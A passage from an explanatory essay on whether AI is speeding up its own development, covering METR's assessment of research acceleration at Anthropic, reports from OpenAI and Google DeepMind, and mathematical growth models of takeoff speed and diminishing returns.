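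A follow-up study of the same data, *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), examines capability more directly by tracing how models gained the ability to process images as well as text. It found that developers rarely added vision to an existing text model by fine-tuning it. Of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generating models, only 50 had labels for combined image and text tasks. Among fine-tunes with such labels, 94.5% came from parents that also had them. About 60% of all vision-language models had no recorded parent.

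Vision therefore seems to have entered these families through a few "founders" that developers built for the purpose, and then spread through their descendants. This fits the idea that design produces new abilities and selection spreads them. However, many vision models contain an existing text model that their makers didn't list as a parent, so the founders were less new than the records suggest. Cebrian also relies on labels, which show that a model accepts images but not how well it understands them.

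### Rivalry, spending and release dates

Competition could lead to more capable AI by making companies spend more or work faster, and executives have described both effects. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Executives have reasons to present their spending as necessary, so such statements are only modest evidence. Releasing a model earlier also gets it to customers sooner, but may have little effect on how fast the company develops the next one.

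A standard economic model of contests shows how rivalry could raise spending. Suppose *n* identical companies compete for a market worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when each company spends

*V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

Two companies competing for a market worth $100 billion would spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion in total. Five would spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total. A company without rivals would spend almost nothing, because it would win the market anyway.

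In this model, more rivals increase total spending but reduce each company's budget. If the best AI requires one enormous training run, an industry with two companies could therefore produce better AI than an industry with five. The model assumes that the market's size is fixed. But better AI can do more kinds of work and attract new customers, so even a monopolist would gain from improving it.

Competition affects what companies improve as well as how much they spend. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues as warning that markets can reward early release over safety. He also cites a post by Will Rinehart arguing that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making AI behave as intended. Both could be true, since customers want new models soon and want them to follow instructions.

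None of this shows how much of the industry's progress is due to rivalry, because there is no comparable AI industry without competition. The selection account's claim that companies respond to rewards is well supported, but its stronger claim, that progress would stop without rivals, is untested.

### One project or many competitors

Progress spreads across the industry if rivals copy each other's improvements quickly, but a company that can keep its improvements to itself and use them to make more may leave the others behind. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

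Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools. It keeps the main improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools can improve one another, but argued that bursts of such improvement usually run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

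The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

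Yudkowsky put more weight on cumulative advantage, where winning once makes it easier to win again, and on "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

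Hanson expected leaked information and shared standards to keep competitors close together. Today's industry resembles that picture in how improvements spread, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by only about half a year. But how much such a lag matters depends on how fast capability grows. A six-month lead means being about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. So the leaks that keep rivals close today might not do so during an intelligence explosion.

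The size of individual insights also mostly supports Hanson's view. AlphaEvolve's small savings in Google's systems matter mainly because companies can combine many of them. Open models gained vision less gradually, since this depended on a few founding models, but those models came from several organizations and other developers quickly built on them.

Cumulative advantage is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can attempt it, and a company with a successful model can use the revenue to buy computing power for the next one. But no single winner has emerged yet. Investors can finance a challenger, and companies that sell chips or computing power profit from serving several rivals. Hanson listed this dependence on suppliers among the factors that narrow the gap between winners and losers.

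The industry's work is also more recursive than that of Engelbart's team, because AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. Unlike UberTool, they sell much the same tools to everyone, including their competitors. But Anthropic deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research. If companies increasingly keep their best research tools for themselves, the industry will become more like UberTool, and a leader's advantage will depend on how much those tools speed up its research.

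## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their findings are the most detailed public evidence on the self-improvement account's main prediction, that better AI speeds up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published figures on their own research, but each company measured something different.

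### METR's estimate

METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It did not try out the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

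The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Combining easy and hard tests requires an assumption about how ability affects the chance of passing them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula behind a similar index of mathematical ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

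Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty is right 95% of the time, and the next unit adds only about three percentage points. An index built this way can keep rising steadily while scores on the older tests level off.

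METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore consistent with a very small speed-up. METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also rests on evidence it could not publish, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it.

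The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Anthropic also made relatively slow progress for a time before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster.

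Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. Scores from newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The difference matters because a higher rate, unlike a single jump, adds to the lead every month.

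### Separating AI from other causes

Anthropic's computing power was growing both before and after October 2025, but growth at a constant pace can't explain a faster rise in scores. If training compute tripled every year, it would contribute about the same gain each year. METR had Anthropic's figures on training compute and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

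Hiring was harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR concluded that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

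That 80% is a judgment, since nobody compared research at Anthropic with and without AI. If it is right, a rate that doubled would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, because other causes supplied a fifth of the increase. This split assumes that the effects of the different causes can be added together. If AI makes each new employee more productive, part of the gain depends on both hiring and AI and cannot be properly divided between them.

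Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the most important number in the assessment, so they have to take METR's word for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.) Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible reason in a competitive industry.

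Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A shift toward capabilities work could speed up progress without any help from AI, so the check might have helped distinguish that effect from AI's contribution.

People can double the rate of AI progress by devising a new training method, so a doubling isn't sure evidence of recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently driven by *reasoning models*, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models made a one-time jump in capability and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. AI was contributing little to AI research when this acceleration began.

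The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has passed the threshold of a doubled rate. The benchmark data give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so they can't show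 whether the company's speed-up is above or below two.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of attempts to write inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. If success on one task didn't affect success on the other, then without help, agents could finish a project that needed one of each only about 20% of the time.

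The rise from 23% to 46% may not be entirely due to better agents. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and as they learn what agents do well, the success rate goes up even if the agents stay the same. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which would lower the success rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes how much of the work people still did. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour in the research organization. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown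 a lot, so the company couldn't attribute the whole increase to agents. It expected overall progress to rise less than these figures.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code by October, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. When the model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

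Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave no measurement to compare with October's. Conditions may have changed in between, though a few weeks is too short to establish a new trend.

The two statements could also both be true of the same period. Suppose researchers without AI would add 10 points to the index in one year and only 7 in the next, because they have already found the easy improvements. If AI adds the missing 3, the index rises by 10 again, so progress hasn't sped up even though AI supplied 30% of the second year's gain. METR's factor of two is likewise measured against Anthropic's own past, not against how Anthropic would have done without AI, so it could understate AI's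 effect if improvements had become harder to find.

### Code, tasks and capability

The companies' figures describe three quantities that can grow at very different speeds:

| Quantity | Measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code | Code merged per day by a typical Anthropic engineer | 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Completed tasks | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | From 23% to 46% in seven months |
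| Capability growth | Yearly rise in AECI | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

More code doesn't mean equally more research. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. A simple model shows how such an estimate works. Let research output be

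(code)^½ × (other work)^½

If code has a weight of one half, eight times as much code with other work unchanged gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. A weight of one quarter gives about 1.7 times as much. The result depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as good ideas and careful analysis.

More research doesn't translate directly into faster capability growth either, because computing power also matters. Cotra works backward from a doubled rate of progress to how much more work researchers would have to get done. In this calculation, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

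1. Training compute keeps growing at its old pace, so algorithms must supply all of the acceleration. Suppose compute used to contribute 4 points of progress a year and algorithms 6. To reach 20 points, algorithms must now contribute 16, or about 2.7 times as much. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two have equal weight, as code and other work did above, then doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
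3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the labour needed to keep up the pace is higher still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it is weak support, because the range would be roughly three to five times instead of four to nine if labour had a weight of two thirds in step 2. The polls are also poor evidence, and METR treats them as very loose. In an earlier review of Anthropic's staff surveys, METR (2026) objected to their small samples and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

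The calculation is useful because it shows how much of the speed-up is lost between each step and the next. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a smaller example, estimating that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Anyone who mistakes a rise in code or finished tasks for faster AI progress will therefore expect too much. A modest rise in capability growth also doesn't show that AI does little of the work.

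### What is getting harder to measure

In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One problem is test saturation, which increasingly affects Anthropic's benchmarks. By the formula above, models that score 95% and 98% can be as far apart in ability as models that score 50% and 73%. Near the top, a few mislabelled questions can hide such a gap or create a false one.

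Harder tests take more human work to calibrate. METR's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate those times, suppose three people each attempt the same 100 tasks. If each task takes eight hours, they need a little over one working year in total. If each takes a month, they need about 24 working years, and the tasks may be too easy for new models by the time they finish.

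An index also depends on which tests go into it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and tasks for agents, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index owes more to mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because programming skill matters more for starting a feedback loop. But most of these tests have clear answers, unlike much AI research, and agents did badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended research questions. METR accordingly limits its estimate to "well-specified tasks".

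### What a test of cause would need

On the selection account, progress speeds up because competition pushes companies to spend more and to improve what earns a reward. Epoch AI found acceleration in mathematics and programming, which companies had deliberately targeted. It found none on a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test and may have missed a change, but the pattern fits the idea that gains follow rewards.

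METR's 80% estimate attributes the source of improvements to AI, which doesn't refute the selection account. AI may produce more improvements, while competition leads Anthropic to pay for them and determines which ones it keeps. The selection account's central claim is that progress would stop without the reward. METR's study can't test that claim, because Anthropic's rewards never stopped during the period it covered.

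Comparing companies helps a little to separate the two explanations. Google DeepMind has vast resources and faces the same rivals as Anthropic, yet it reported a steady rate of progress while Anthropic's roughly doubled. If competition alone set the pace, both should have sped up. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets less of a speed-up because its models are worse at coding and research, which would fit the self-improvement account. But the companies used different indexes. AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, so heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee acceleration.

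A better test would vary the AI and the reward separately. One company could randomly assign research teams to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier, with equal staff and computing power. Some teams with each model would compete for a large prize, and the others would have no rivals. Every team would try to reduce the computing power needed to train a small model to a fixed score on a test that no team had seen. If teams with the newer model made much faster progress whether or not they had rivals, the quality of the AI doing the research would be the main cause. If the prize made the larger difference, that would be evidence for selection pressure.

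This would be a larger version of Zhang and colleagues' comparison of original and improved agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. To look for compounding, the company would repeat the test with each new generation of models and see whether the advantage over the year-old model kept growing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But whether acceleration can sustain itself also depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder, which growth models are meant to capture.

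No AI company has published such an experiment, and competition discourages it, because half the teams would have to work with worse tools. The teams would also share code that newer models had already improved. It would be easier to measure the slowdown when an outage or a ban makes a model unavailable, but researchers can switch to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work involving its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If researchers lost their best coding agent, they would probably switch to the second best, and the slowdown would reflect only the difference between the two.

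## Mathematical models of takeoff speed

Whether AI progress speeds up or fades depends on how fast AI gets better at research compared with how fast the remaining improvements get harder. The simplest growth models combine the two into one number. Let *A* be an AI system's capability, and suppose its growth depends only on its present level:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

The left side is the growth in capability per unit of time. The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly growth depends on current capability. If *p* is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if *p* is below 1, each takes longer. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before it.

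Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months:

| *p* | First two doublings | Tenth doubling alone | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.9 months | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 11.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

Ten doublings, which take three years in one case and ten years in another, make the system about a thousand times as capable. But the time taken by the first two doublings differs by less than two months between the cases, so it is hard to distinguish them using early measurements.

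With *p* at 1.2, capability would reach infinity after about 46 months, a point called a vertical asymptote or *singularity*. Nobody modelling AI seems to expect a real system to reach infinite capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats an asymptote as a sign that the equation must fail at some earlier point. He cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the percentage growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to the population's size, which corresponds to a *p* of 2. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so an equation can fit a long record and still fail before its asymptote.

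### What determines the exponent

Several recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halves the percentage by which the same researchers can improve it each year.

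Now let AI do all the research, and let *A* be its efficiency, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. Research labour is then computing power *C* times efficiency *A*. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1+λ−β)

which is the first equation again, with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one.

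Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the same comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but they use a ratio, *r* = λ/β. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The two measures are related by

*p* = 1 + β(*r* − 1)

so *r* and *p* pass 1 together, but they are otherwise different numbers. An *r* of 1.4 gives a *p* of 1.2 if β is 0.5, and a *p* of 1.1 if β is 0.25. An estimate of *r* can therefore show whether progress would accelerate without showing how quickly.

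Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this with estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
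| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Language models are the most relevant field, though one such range is a weak basis for expecting an explosion when the others are also consistent with a slowdown.

A value above 1 would also imply something narrower than Good's intelligence explosion because, as Ord points out, a model of efficiency describes a growing number of AI workers that are no smarter than before. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

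### Fast growth without an asymptote

In the equation with *A*^*p*, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If growth is proportional to *A* log *A* instead, capability eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at all times. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others produce more work that it can build on.

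This kind of growth is rare among smooth equations, but it becomes the normal case once a model allows for generation time. A new AI system can't help build its successor until it exists, so capability rises in steps. A finite number of steps, however large each one is, leads to a finite capability. An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations in a limited time, which requires generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough.

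Two of Ord's examples show how little the size of the steps affects whether capability reaches infinity in finite time. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2^*A*. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. The total time is finite but the gains add up without limit, so capability reaches infinity in finite time.

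But the sum in the second example is about 100 years, and for most of that century capability would barely change. In the first example, a system that starts at 1 reaches 2,048 in less than two years, and the next step takes it to a number with more than 600 digits. Whether a model has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to takeoff speed. The time taken by the first several doublings is a better guide to how much time society would have.

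In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled how generation time could fall. He imagined AI researchers who work on faster chips and also run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Real chips take time to design and manufacture, however fast the designers think. Ord expects every loop to have a minimum generation time. Rewriting the tools around a model can take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops also cover the smallest part of the work, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops also improve.

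Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production, each with longer delays than the last. According to the paper, the first two are more likely than not to accelerate after full automation, and an explosion that draws on all three is very likely to accelerate eventually. If so, a weak software loop would delay an intelligence explosion but not rule it out.

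The effect of a minimum generation time depends on how far growth goes. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 6 months, and later ones shorten as they do when *p* is 1.2, but none can take less than 3 months:

| | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings | 35 months | 38 months |
| Twenty doublings | 43 months | 68 months |
| Unlimited doublings | 46 months | Never |

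The minimum has little effect on the first thousandfold gain but a large effect on the next. From the sixth generation on, growth is an ordinary exponential. Ord thinks a real explosion might go through the same stages. Human-paced exponential growth would accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential, and finally plateau as capability nears some limit.

He stresses that this isn't reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

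#### Measuring the curve

Rising growth rates aren't enough to establish that growth will reach a vertical asymptote. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach an asymptote. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future course of growth, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or exclude one without strong assumptions.

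Another problem is the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved at a steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating, but each equal gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability has the same property, so a value of *p* means little without the scale used to measure it.

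Some measures can reach infinity without an intelligence explosion. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so it could rise sharply while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would better indicate whether an explosion is approaching.

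### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

The calculation of *p* assumed that research needs only AI labour. But researchers also test their ideas, and in AI most tests use a lot of computing power. If the supply of computing power stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, the outcome depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole process. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as much labour with the same computing power:

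| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 30 times as much |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could never do more than double output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

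Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow as the best models grow, so they instead measured how many experiments near the size of the best models a company can afford. Such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. In that case, software could cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone would eventually have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

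The two results leave the question open. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. To estimate research computing power, Whitfill and Wu applied one reported ratio to every company and year: in 2024, OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because that estimate is about the number of large experiments a company can run, and the assumption determines that number.

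Companies can often use small experiments to predict what would happen at full scale. If AI gets better at making these predictions, companies would need fewer expensive tests. Whitfill and Wu's model holds this skill constant, so it can't show how much an improvement would help.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, objects to another assumption in the standard models, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. No number of first-year students would do the work of a leading AI researcher. He therefore splits AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of that work it does per unit of computing power.

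A software-driven intelligence explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed amount of computing power must be divided among them. Each type of improvement has a return, similar to *r*, and both returns must exceed 1.

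For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Both are continuous yearly rates:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep going.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. These estimates give a return of 3.45.

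The 95% intervals for the returns are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 49% of the 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs that Tadepalli drew, both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. There is less uncertainty about which return is lower. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which makes it the likelier bottleneck. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

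The capability estimate depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research. If much of the remaining work is open-ended, like the questions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on, agents with a longer time horizon would automate less of it than Tadepalli assumes.

His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's question remains unanswered. This omission may also inflate the efficiency estimate. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computing power over the same years. If part of the gain in efficiency came from larger experiments, the return to research labour alone would be lower than 1.07, and a small reduction would put it below the threshold.

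### The case for diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that self-improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research without people. If this threshold works like Yudkowsky's *k*, each unit of improvement now leads to another 0.1 to 0.2 units. Self-improvement would then add 11% to 25% to the progress from other sources. The range of 0.1 to 0.2 is far below Tadepalli's lower limit for efficiency, which is 0.45.

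Naam's case has four parts, according to a summary by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*:

1. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
2. AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research by less.
3. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money.
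4. There is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

The first point describes how much AI can do now, and it will weaken as agents complete longer tasks. The second is already in the growth models as β, so it can't settle the question without a measurement of how fast returns diminish. The third is strong if computing power and labour are poor substitutes for each other, and much weaker if they are good ones.

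The fourth point has held up worst. Naam wrote in September 2026, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. So Naam may be right about diminishing returns even though progress has accelerated, because companies can sustain acceleration for years by spending more. A self-sustaining loop wouldn't need ever larger budgets.

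In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that very large teams of AI agents will bring dramatic gains. This is a claim about λ in Jones's equation. If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in agents, from a thousand to a million, makes progress only about 32 times as fast. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) likewise accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

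Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Smith, uses progress in mathematics to argue the opposite. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that this was possible because computers can check the results and let AI practise thousands of times, and that the same is true of AI research. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed.

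The comparison is convincing for problems such as making a training run cheaper, where a computer can measure success. It is less convincing for choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls many of his critics' objections compelling and says he has long argued that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity. Ord also thinks progress may level off in fields without checkable answers, even with unlimited computing power. The disagreement between Patel and Naam is therefore partly about how much of AI research computers can check.

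### Analysis: what outside pressure would change

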